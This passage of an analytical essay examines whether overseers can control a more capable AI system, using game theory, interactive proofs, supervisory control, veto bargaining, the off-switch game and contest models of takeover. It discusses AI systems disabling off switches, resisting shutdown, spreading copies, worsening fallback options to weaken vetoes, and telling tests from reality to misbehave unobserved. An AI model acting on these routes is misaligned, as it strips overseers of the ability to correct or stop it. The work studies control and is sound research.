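A *finite automaton* is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state together with the opponent's move determines its next state. The more states it has, the more it can keep track of. In Ben-Porath's model, each player chooses an automaton, possibly at random, before play begins. The two machines then play a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and repeat it forever. Only the long-run average payoff matters.

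Let H's machine have $n$ states and A's have $Q(n)$, with $Q(n)$ at least as large as $n$. Ben-Porath proves that A's advantage disappears as $n$ grows if

$$\frac{\ln Q(n)}{n} \to 0.$$

In matching pennies, where A now wins if the coins match, this means that A's share of wins approaches one-half as $n$ grows. This happens even if A has $n^{100}$ states, because A would need exponentially more states than H to keep an advantage.

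H can protect itself by choosing a list of $n$ moves in advance by coin toss and repeating it forever. Suppose H has 1,000 states, and so a list of 1,000 moves, while A has a million states. Each time the list restarts, A is in one of its million states. Because A's designer didn't know the tosses, A has at most about a 2 in a billion chance of matching 600 or more of the moves from any particular state. The chance that at least one of the million states allows this is therefore at most about 0.2 percent. If none does, A wins fewer than 60 percent of the rounds in every repetition of the list, however long the game lasts.

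A much larger machine could record H's whole list and then copy it. Ben-Porath shows that A can win almost every round if its number of states grows faster than $e^{cn \ln n}$, for some constant $c$. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) find that about $2^n$ states are enough in matching pennies. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) proves that a single machine of roughly this size can beat every $n$-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that a much smaller one can't.

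This protection is weaker than "exponentially larger" suggests. A machine with $2^{1000}$ states needs only 1,000 bits of working memory, or 125 bytes, so almost any computer could record H's list of 1,000 moves and start winning. It wouldn't need very long either, since Neyman and Spencer report that an opponent with unlimited memory can predict nearly all of H's moves when the number of rounds is much larger than $n \log n$.

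H would do better to toss a new coin every round, because A's memory would then be no help. Ben-Porath's theorem is more useful for players who can randomise when choosing a strategy but not while carrying it out.

In this theorem, "more capable" means having more internal states, and H's guarantee covers only its average result in a game with fixed moves. The theorem assumes that A learns about H's machine only by playing against it. If A could read H's list, it could win every round with a machine no larger than H's. People who rely on an AI system's limited memory for protection would therefore also have to keep their plans secret.

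### Checking a more powerful party's answers

H can also benefit from A's greater ability without trusting A. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but possibly dishonest party tries to convince a weaker one that a statement is true. The weaker party asks random questions that would probably expose a false statement.

One example concerns *graphs*, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. Suppose A claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, and H has no quick way to check. H can test the claim as follows:

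1. H secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. H shuffles the labels on its dots at random and shows A the result.
3. A has to identify which graph H chose.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, A can always answer correctly, given enough computing power. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so A can only guess. For example, suppose each graph is a row of four dots, labelled 1-2-3-4 in one and 2-4-1-3 in the other. There are 12 ways to label such a row, since reading it backwards doesn't change the graph. Shuffling either graph produces each of the 12 equally often, so A learns nothing from the result about how H's coin landed.

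If H repeats the test with new coin tosses, a false claim survives 20 rounds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is less than one in a million. This limit doesn't depend on A's intelligence or computing power. It does depend on A not seeing the coin, because otherwise A could give the right answer every time even if its claim was false.

Interactive proofs work for a very wide range of questions. In the standard definition, H has to finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A has unlimited computing power. The class of yes-or-no questions for which A can convince H of a true "yes", but has only a small chance of convincing H of a false one, is called IP. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however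 long it takes. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that these two classes are the same:

$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}.$$

PSPACE includes the question of whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A could therefore convince H that a winning strategy exists even if H played poorly and could not find one quickly.

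Here, "more capable" means having more computing power, and H controls the chance of accepting a false answer. H can't make A cooperate, so A could refuse to take part or give bad answers that lead H to reject a true claim. A real AI system might also lack the computing power to prove some true claims in this way. Even if A could prove only true claims, it could influence H by choosing which ones to prove, much as the prosecutor influenced the judge by choosing which evidence to collect.

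The question also has to be stated exactly. The town council could use an interactive proof to check whether a pumping schedule would keep the reservoir below a certain level in every rainfall pattern covered by a computer model. But a proof about the model wouldn't guarantee that the streets stay dry, because a pump could break or a storm could be worse than any in the model.

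## What a veto is worth

An overseer who can't match an AI system at any task may still be able to block its actions, just as a caretaker with the only key to a laboratory can keep a brilliant chemist out without knowing any chemistry. The value of this veto depends on whether the system has another way to act, how badly people need the work the veto would stop, and whether the system can change the mechanism that blocks it.

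### Which events a supervisor can block

The engineers Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham set out a general theory of blocking, called supervisory control theory, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). It covers systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting or a message arriving. A *supervisor* watches the events and can disable some of them, called *controllable* events. It cannot disable the rest, called *uncontrollable* events, and it cannot make any event happen.

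Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, includes a machine with three states. Suppose that breaking down is its only uncontrollable event:

| State | Possible event | Next state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Start | Working | Yes |
| Working | Finish | Idle | Yes |
| Working | Break down | Down | No |
| Down | Repair | Idle | Yes |

The supervisor can enforce the rule "the machine never runs again after a breakdown" by disabling repairs. But a breakdown can follow any start, so the supervisor can enforce "the machine never breaks down" only by keeping the machine idle forever.

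In general, a supervisor can enforce a rule only if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Let $L$ be the set of all sequences of events that can physically happen, $K$ the set of sequences that the rule allows, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. $\overline{K}$ contains every sequence in $K$ and every beginning of one. The condition is

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

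In words, if an uncontrollable event can physically follow any beginning of an allowed sequence, the rule must allow the resulting sequence too. The rule against breakdowns fails because it allows "start" but not "start, break down". Ramadge and Wonham prove that, for any nonempty $K$, a supervisor can hold a system to exactly the sequences in $K$ if and only if $K$ meets this condition and includes the beginnings of all its sequences. If a rule fails the condition, there is always a single least restrictive way to tighten it until it passes, though the result may allow nothing.

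The same reasoning applies to an overseer who decides whether an AI agent gets network access but can't stop the agent from copying itself elsewhere once it has access. The overseer can prevent copying only by refusing access. A firewall that reliably blocked copying would make it a controllable event, and the overseer could then allow access safely. The agent's intelligence matters only because it affects which events can happen and which of them the overseer can block. A more capable agent may well be able to cause more uncontrollable events.

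A supervisor can be very simple. In another of the survey's examples, a cat and a mouse wander through a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. It has to keep them out of the same room and make sure both can always get back to where they started. A supervisor with only two internal states can do this without predicting where either animal will go. When one animal leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the other in.

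A supervisor with a veto still needs to see what the system does. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding a supervisor is easy when it can observe every event, but computationally intractable in general when it can't. People overseeing an AI system will rarely see everything it does.

They may also be wrong about which events they can block. Cutting the electricity is often suggested as a last resort, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the AI was running. On-site backup power also kept data centres going in two recent events when the grid connection failed. In the theory's terms, those officials cannot yet disable the event "the AI keeps running", because they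 cannot reliably make the AI lose power.

### The outcome after a veto

Even if a veto always works, its value depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens when the overseer uses it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) show how strong this effect is in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using a model in which an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a default budget takes effect.

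Suppose an AI system A runs a town's water service and proposes the service's budget. The council H can only accept or veto the proposal. We measure the budget in millions above or below what the council wants, so H wants 0, and A wants 10. H dislikes a budget that is too low as much as one that is too high by the same amount, and it accepts a proposal that is exactly as good as the default. A knows all this and makes one proposal.

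| Default | What H would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 |
| −9 | −9 to 9 | 9 |
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 |
| 0 | Only 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | 3 |

With a default of −4, A proposes 4, the highest budget that H would accept. With a default of −9, A can get 9, and with −12, it gets everything it wants. If the default is 0, the budget stays at 0 because H already has what it wants and vetoes any change. If the default is 3, the budget also stays there, since H would accept only a lower budget and A won't propose one.

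In the first two rows, H uses its veto perfectly and still ends up exactly as far from its goal as if it had rejected the proposal. The veto guarantees that H does no worse than the default, but A gets all the benefit of agreement.

A can therefore weaken the veto by making the default worse. If A can worsen the default from −4 to −9, the budget rises from 4 to 9, even though H has the same right to refuse and uses it just as well. Romer and Rosenthal rule this out by assuming that the law sets the default. But one of their examples suggests what could happen if A controlled it. A highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more they will approve. If the department also maintained the old bridge, it would gain by neglecting it.

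An AI system that runs an essential service could be in the same position without sabotaging anything. The default also gets worse if staff forget how to run the pumps by hand, or if the town sells the old timer. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, which requires shutdown to be acceptable on average, is one way to limit how bad the default can get.

This is a practical problem for proposed AI "kill switches". McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Such a plan is worth having even if nobody ever uses the switch. In the example, a fallback that improved the default from −9 to −4 would save the council 5 million a year, because A could no longer demand as much. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that switches can cut off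 anything from a single chip to an entire data centre, and that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. A switch that affects only the misbehaving system gives its owner a better default and therefore a stronger veto.

A stricter rule can even help the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal discuss plans to cut wasteful public spending by resetting agencies' budgets to zero at regular intervals, so that each has to justify its spending from scratch. They argue that this could *raise* spending on services that nobody wants to lose, because the alternative to the agency's proposal would be no service at all. A law that shut down an essential AI service every year unless legislators approved its terms could help the proposer in the same way.

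### Other kinds of bargaining

The results in the table depend on A making a single proposal and knowing exactly what H would accept. If A can make another offer, H may do better by rejecting some proposals that are better than the default in order to get better ones later, according to *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022). But H has to live with the default in the meantime, which is hard if the default leaves a town without water.

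The veto holder can also gain if the proposer doesn't know what the veto holder would refuse. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies such a proposer, who can offer a menu of options. The proposer often does best to offer so many that the veto holder gets their favourite outcome. An overseer could therefore benefit from keeping secret what it would refuse, but a system that was very good at predicting people would reduce this advantage. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that a proposer can also weaken a veto by revealing only some of what it knows.

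A group that decides by majority may have much less protection than a single veto holder. Suppose three voters start with 30 each, and A, which has nothing, can propose a new division of the 90 as often as it likes. Each successful proposal becomes the new default:

| Division | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | A | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| Proposal 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | Voters 1 and 2 |
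| Proposal 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| Proposal 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | Voters 2 and 3 |

Each vote makes a majority better off than the current default, yet after three votes A has almost everything. The voters in this example don't consider what A will propose next. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that even when voters do look ahead, a proposer who can keep making proposals gets their favourite outcome in many settings, including dividing money, whatever the initial default was. If each voter in the example had a veto, voter 3 could have stopped the first proposal.

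### Vetoing what one can't judge

Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what each proposal would do, but an overseer of a far more capable AI system may not. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which a proposer privately sees eight possible policies and picks one to propose. A policy is worth $x$ to the proposer and $2 - x$ to the veto holder, while the default is worth 0 to both. Most policies benefit both sides, but the proposer prefers those with a high $x$, which are worst for the veto holder. The veto holder can evaluate the proposal only a quarter of the time.

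A veto holder who always trusted the proposer would lose on average, because the proposer would too often choose a policy that was bad for the veto holder. Always refusing proposals they can't evaluate would also be a mistake. Only a veto holder who could evaluate a proposal would then accept it, so the proposer would have no reason to propose a harmful policy, and every proposal would be worth accepting unless no good policy existed. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, the proposer offers a mutually beneficial policy about 84 percent of the time. A veto holder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it only about 17 percent of the time, and the overall acceptance rate is 34 percent.

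Both sides lose a lot from this distrust:

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer's average | Veto holder's average |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer picks freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer commits to mutually beneficial policies | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Chance picks one of the eight policies | 0.90 | 1.03 |

A veto holder still does no worse than the default on average, but gets only about a tenth of what they would gain from a random choice. The problem gets worse when the proposer has more policies to choose from. With three or fewer, a veto holder is better off accepting a proposal even if they can't evaluate it. With four or more, accepting is too risky because the proposer may have picked the policy to suit itself. An AI system that can find more ways to do a task could therefore be less useful to people who have only a veto. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that both sides can gain if the veto holder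 is able to evaluate proposals more often, so AI developers might have their own reasons to make their systems easier to check.

### Leaving the off switch alone

All these models assume that the proposer can't remove the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an AI that could disable its off switch would choose not to.

In their game, A is considering an action worth some amount $U$ to the human H. H knows $U$, but A doesn't. A can act at once, bypassing H, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also *defer* by proposing the action and waiting for H to allow it or switch A off. A wants whatever is best for H.

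Suppose that $U$ is equally likely to be +10 or −8. If A acts, H gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 on average. If A defers and H never makes mistakes, H allows the action when it is worth 10 and switches A off when it is worth −8, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A does best to defer because H's decision gives it information it doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever A thinks the action could be either good or bad.

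Now suppose that H makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever value the action has. Deferring is then worth

$$0.5(1-e)(10) + 0.5e(-8) = 5 - 9e.$$

This is more than 1 only if $e$ is less than 4/9, or about 44 percent. Above that, A serves H better by ignoring the switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also gives the human a fixed chance of acting irrationally. In the original paper, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

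A 44 percent error rate leaves a lot of room for human mistakes, but it shrinks quickly as A becomes more confident that the action is good:

| A's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which A defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

An AI that is better at predicting what people want will usually be more confident, and so will tolerate fewer human mistakes before it ignores a veto. Sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the threshold depends on how confident the AI is, not on whether it is right. An AI that was 99 percent sure of what people want, but badly mistaken, would ignore the people who could correct it. Designers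 could make the AI less confident than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful.

The game also assumes that H knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, H knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, and A knows which version a piece of code was written for. Running the code has these values:

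| Computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If A always defers, H does best to allow the code only on the new version, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if A runs old code without asking and defers only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that serves a perfectly rational human can have a good reason to bypass the switch. Garber and colleagues prove that if A knows everything H knows, it loses nothing by never deferring. An AI far more capable than people might come close to knowing everything they know, except perhaps about their own wishes.

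### The assumption behind deference

The off-switch game's main assumption is that A is trying to serve H. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states, as the first of three premises, that the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Critics can object that the result depends on this assumption. Suppose instead that A gets 10 from the action whatever it is worth to H. Deferring to a perfect human is then worth only 5 to A, because H will switch A off half the time, so A disables the switch. Neither H nor the switch has changed, so H's power to block depended on A's goals.

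The assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly, though. Suppose A values the action at $U + b$, where $b$ is a private benefit. Acting is worth $1 + b$ to A, and deferring to a perfect human is worth $0.5(10 + b) = 5 + b/2$, so deferring is better when $b$ is less than 8. Below 8, A agrees with H about when the action should go ahead, even though they disagree about how good it is. Above 8, A wants to act even when the action harms H.

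Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines an AI beyond that point. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and it threatens to fight back when people say they will shut it down. They then argue that it should want to be shut down because it can't be sure which colour is their favourite. The future they would build without it would probably contain plenty of that colour, which may matter more to the AI than the paperclips. But if the AI learned the colour, it could make the right paperclips and would no longer have that reason to accept shutdown.

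Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that it still usefully shows designers that good intentions alone don't make an AI defer. An AI that was certain of what people wanted would ignore anyone who might make a mistake, so it also has to be uncertain and treat people's decisions as evidence of what they want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even uncertain agents might not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI had another source of information about a person's wishes, it might disable the switch, use that source and then decide for itself.

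The critics are right that the theorem gives a helpful AI a reason to leave a veto in place but gives people no way to keep one over an AI that wants to remove it. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, bypassing the switch is an uncontrollable event in this game. If A physically couldn't reach the switch, H's veto wouldn't depend on A's goals, although A could still worsen the default.

### Blocking and bringing about

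A veto holder can always force only one outcome, the default. If there are two possibilities, blocking one brings about the other, so a council that can stop an AI system from running can make sure it is off. With more possibilities, someone else chooses which proposals the veto holder considers, so the council could veto bad pumping schedules for years without getting a good one.

Ramadge and Wonham's original theory has the same limitation, since a supervisor that only disables events can't make a machine start work. Golaszewski and Ramadge extended the theory in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* to cover supervisors that can also make events happen. An overseer could gain this ability by having staff who can run the pumps themselves, or a second system to turn to. Either would let the council bring about a result it wanted, and would also improve the default.

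People could therefore have a reliable veto over a superintelligence and still be unable to direct it. For example, they might be able to stop it from releasing a virus but not to make it cure a disease. They would have control in Chin and colleagues' sense only if all they wanted was to prevent particular outcomes and they could accept the default.

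## Resources, speed and the designer's position

The town council can switch off its AI system because the council controls the switch. If the system controlled it instead, their positions would be reversed, though neither would have become more or less clever. "Capable" can therefore mean two things. *Skill* is what an agent can do with fixed resources, information and permissions. *Situated capability* is what an agent can achieve with the resources, information and permissions it actually has. A locksmith locked in a cell without tools has more skill at opening doors than the guard, but less situated capability, because the guard has the key.

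Benchmarks mostly measure skill, but whether an overseer H can control an AI system A depends on situated capability.

### A simple contest

Suppose each side's strength is its skill $s$ multiplied by its resources $r$, and its chance of winning a contest is its share of the total strength:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{s_A r_A}{s_A r_A + s_H r_H}.$$

If A has ten times H's skill but a hundredth of H's resources, A's strength is 10 × 1 = 10 and H's is 1 × 100 = 100. A then wins 10/110, or 9 percent, of the time. With equal resources, A would win 91 percent of the time.

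If A's resources grow by 20 percent each period while H's stay fixed, the two sides are level when $1.2^t = 10$, which takes about 13 periods. If H's resources grow by 5 percent each period, it takes about 17. If they grow as fast as A's, A's chance stays at 9 percent.

These figures depend on the rule that turns strength into a chance of winning. Some contests favour the stronger side much more heavily:

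| Rule | A's chance at the start | After 13 periods | After 25 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total strength | 9% | 52% | 91% |
| Share after cubing each strength | 0.1% | 55% | 99.9% |
| The stronger side always wins | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A overtakes H at the same time under all three rules, but H's risk of losing before then depends heavily on the rule. If there is a contest every period and one loss is final, H has only an even chance of surviving the first five contests under the first rule. Under the last rule, H cannot lose until A overtakes it, and then it loses at once.

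The model also assumes that enough resources can make up for any lack of skill, which isn't always true. A thousand people who can't read Hungarian will translate it no better than one. Similarly, if H can win only by recognising a kind of sabotage that no human reviewer understands, hiring more reviewers won't help. Skill can't always make up for a lack of resources either. An AI system that can't affect anything outside its computer has no usable resources for this contest, so ten times the skill wouldn't help it.

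So the 9 percent and the 13 periods are only illustrations. Under the other rules too, someone who compares only skill can pick the wrong favourite, and a large lead in resources may not last if the other side's resources grow faster.

### Speed

Aguirre illustrates his argument from speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's pace. During one eight-hour night, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. In Clark's (2025) account of the argument in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't keep waiting for someone so slow, so they find ways to make decisions without the boss.

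*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, imagines a company that runs 100 times as fast as its chief executive. It also compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Aguirre argues that even if General Motors' bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" wouldn't apply.

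The effect of speed depends on whether the company needs permission to act. Suppose it does, and every hour of its work takes the chief executive an hour to review. If the chief executive runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, each review takes 50 company hours, so the company works for one hour in every 51. The chief executive is still in control, but a rival that skips the reviews gets 51 times as much done. If the company can instead act until someone stops it, an hour's delay in noticing a problem allows 50 hours of unwanted work, which can make the right to interrupt nearly useless.

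The resources needed for control matter because Aguirre expects competition to push people into giving it up. A commander or chief executive whose rivals use faster AI systems may feel unable to keep checking every decision and could end up just clicking "yes, go ahead".

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that physical experiments limit how quickly even a superintelligence can learn. If a project takes ten months of thought and ten months of experiments, thinking 100 times as fast shortens it from 20 months to 10.1. The paper adds that compulsory approvals slow down fast agents the most. A team that needs six months of planning can wait for a three-month permit in the meantime without delay, but a system that finishes planning in a day has to wait almost three more months. These limits apply to building a factory or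 testing a drug, but they offer much less protection against an AI system that copies software or persuades someone by email.

### Copies, secrets and timing

Developers can add copies of an AI system much faster than a population can grow. *The Problem* points out that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. Copies can also make threats against a system ineffective. Rudnick cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people couldn't punish an AI for breaking a promise if it had backups in many places. Shutting down such a system requires finding every copy. If searchers have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 300 copies, they have only about a 5 percent chance of finding them all.

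Copies of an AI system need hardware and electricity, which people may control. Identical copies share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will often work on the rest. People can also run copies of AI systems for their own purposes, including monitoring.

Either side can have an information advantage. An AI system may have read a lot about how people think and how their safeguards work. Its overseers can examine its inputs and parts of its internal workings, though they may not understand what they find. They can also erase its memory and repeat a conversation with different wording, which it can't do to them.

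Moving first helps H if the first move removes some of A's options, as when a developer builds a system without a network connection. It can hurt H if A can then study a fixed safeguard for gaps. A may also be able to choose when a contest happens. In the growth example, if A has only one chance to challenge H, waiting 25 periods raises its chance of winning from 9 to 91 percent. H would rather have the contest at the start, but may not know that one is coming.

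### What the designer chooses

The designers of an AI system have some say over its goals, the information it receives and what it remembers, whereas a chess player can't choose any of these for an opponent.

The designers' greatest advantage may be that they choose the AI's goals. Rudnick discusses an example from Yudkowsky and Bostrom in which someone offers Gandhi a button that would remove his wish to be peaceful. He wouldn't press it, because what he would do afterwards conflicts with his present values. If designers gave an AI a good goal early on, it would have a similar reason to keep that goal as it became more capable.

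This advantage depends on how well the designers can instil the goal. In his chapter, Aguirre describes AI as grown rather than designed. He argues that developers can train a system to behave well but have no method for making it reliably *care* about what people care about. Rudnick quotes Yudkowsky's related point that a self-modifying AI may treat human-written code as merely information about what people think the code should be.

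Some AI companies hope to have each AI system help align the next, more capable one. Aguirre parodies this plan with the fern again. A first-grader likes the fern's pleasant fronds and so looks after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step might seem to work, but the company would serve the fern only to the extent that the people running it happened to care about children and ferns. Unlike the fern, developers can test each system in the chain and discard the ones that fail.

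Control over inputs and memory lets designers make tests hard to distinguish from reality. Suppose 99 of every 100 situations that A faces are tests. Misbehaving in a real situation gains it $G$, while misbehaving in a test costs it $L$. If A can't tell them apart, misbehaviour pays only if

$$0.01\,G > 0.99\,L,$$

so the gain has to be more than 99 times the loss. But suppose A becomes good at spotting tests, and judges each situation correctly 99 percent of the time. In 10,000 situations, it correctly identifies 99 of the 100 real ones and mistakes 99 of the 9,900 tests for real ones. When it thinks a situation is real, it is therefore right half the time, and misbehaving pays if $G$ is greater than $L$. A gain in skill has removed most of the protection that H's position provided, even though H still runs just as many tests.

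Aguirre argues that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence "regardless of initial constraints", and gives this as one reason they can't have meaningful control over it. But Aguirre also accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, using formally verified systems (systems mathematically proven to meet a specification) whose capabilities people expand gradually and with extreme care. If that is possible, the initial constraints do matter, at least for some designs.

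### Buying power

The economist Joshua Gans models the contest as one that the stronger side always wins. In Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, people and an AI live in a "jungle" economy, where each agent can take everything from anyone weaker. Someone who switches on an AI faces a *control problem* if three conditions hold:

1. The AI and its maker have different interests.
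2. The AI wants more resources than its maker and everyone no stronger than the maker hold between them.
3. The AI has more power than its maker.

When all three conditions hold, the maker loses everything to the AI. The third condition is about power, meaning the ability to take resources. Intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it, so even a simple machine could do so if it commanded an army.

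In Gans's model, people can't join forces, so the AI only needs to be stronger than each person individually. Governments, companies and armies exist largely to overcome the weakness of people acting alone, so the model leaves out much of humanity's power.

Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no resources and no power, and has to buy power. Imagine that people hold 100 units between them, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. Overpowering a share $y$ of them costs $100ky^2$, so the AI keeps

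$$100y - 100ky^2.$$

If $k$ is 1, overpowering half the people brings in 50 units and uses up 25. Overpowering everyone brings in 100 and uses up 100, so the AI does best to stop at half. If $k$ is 1/4, overpowering everyone uses up only 25 and leaves the AI with 75, the most it can get. In general, the AI takes everything if each further step brings in more than it uses up.

A more skilful AI would probably have a lower $k$, so the model gives one exact sense in which skill could become power. But an AI with no resources can't take a first step that requires them. Gans therefore has to assume that this step requires none, and notes that philosophers usually explain it by persuasion or trade. If gaining any power at all used up a fixed amount of resources, even one unit, and nobody would lend or give the AI that amount, the takeover couldn't begin.

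### Copying the other side's strategy

People could also try to cancel an AI's advantage in skill by using the same methods as the AI. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people split into 99 groups, each as large and as effective as the AI, symmetry suggests that each group should end up with 1 percent of the influence over the future, leaving humanity with 99 percent.

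In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Paul Christiano examines the premise of this argument, which came from Jessica Taylor. The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know exactly what they want in the long run.

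In the contest model, an AI with ten times people's skill and 1 percent of the resources has a strength of 10 against people's 99, so it wins 9 percent of the time. If people can use AI systems of their own to match its skill, its chance of winning falls to 1 percent.

Christiano thinks the assumption is a plausible starting point but lists many ways it could fail. The most important is that people may be able to build smart AI systems but not aligned ones. "Build a really smart AI" would then be a good strategy for anyone who wanted whatever such systems tend to want, and a bad one for everybody else.

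Other failures could happen even if people solved alignment. An AI that doesn't need a living planet can threaten to release a plague, a threat people can't make without endangering themselves. An opponent can also defeat an AI that serves someone's wishes by changing those wishes. People also care about things besides the distant future. If an unaligned AI holds 1 percent of resources and spends all of it on influencing that future, while people spend only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI's share of that spending is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent. This gives the AI as much of an advantage as being ten times as skilful.

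A commenter on the post argues that someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is getting the better position but not understand its play well enough to respond, except by letting a program of their own choose every move. Similarly, people could match the AI's strategy only by giving up the decisions they wanted to keep. Christiano replies that they could give their AI systems broad instructions, such as to gain resources while making sure people remain in control of them. This works only if the systems can be trusted to follow the second half of the instruction.

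Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, accepts that people would probably keep 99 percent of resources if they started with that share, had solved alignment and didn't fight each other. He is less sure how they would get into that position. He worries more that people will fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway. In that case, he expects unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

### The argument from definition

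Some arguments that nobody can control a superintelligence rest on its definition. They face a dilemma, because "more capable" can mean either more skilful or better placed:

| Meaning of "more capable" | Is a superintelligence more capable than people by definition? | Does it follow that they can't control it? |
|---|---|---|
| More skill | Yes | Only if skill becomes power |
| More situated capability | No, it depends on its position | Almost by definition |

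On the second meaning, the claim that people can't control a more capable AI is nearly a tautology, because being more capable partly means getting one's way when others resist. It isn't quite a tautology, because a more powerful agent might choose to obey, or might have more power in general but not over one crucial switch.

Rudnick's argument is a good test of the dilemma. He defines superintelligence by skill, and his crucial premise is that anyone who limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. This would be much easier to accept if "intelligent" meant "powerful". If it means "skilful", the premise is true only if a less skilful overseer in a better position could not limit a superintelligence.

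His comparison with a fair game of chess leaves out such an overseer. He also suggests that once an agent passes some threshold, anyone less intelligent might be unable to limit it, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. In the contest model, no amount of resources could then make up for a lack of skill. That could be true of some contests, but it is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence.

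Aguirre makes a similar argument in a footnote in his chapter, writing that anyone who could understand and predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent. He says only that the impossibility of control "approaches" a mathematical fact, partly because the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. His claim about prediction is plausible if it means predicting everything the system does, but an overseer may need to predict much less, as the council's switch shows.

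A definition of capability can also partly link skill to power. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Researchers can test many of these skills without knowing who would win a conflict. But doing a task well doesn't always give power to whoever does it. A chemist's discovery may belong to the chemist's employer, and an AI system's discoveries could belong to its developer.

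### Does skill become power?

One common argument for the missing premise is that humans dominate much stronger animals because humans plan and cooperate better. This shows that skill *can* lead to power. But those animals didn't design humans, choose human goals or own everything humans needed to survive. People also took many generations to build up their tools and institutions, and no other species was watching them for signs of trouble. The example is therefore weaker evidence about an AI that starts out under human supervision, though it would become more relevant if that supervision lapsed.

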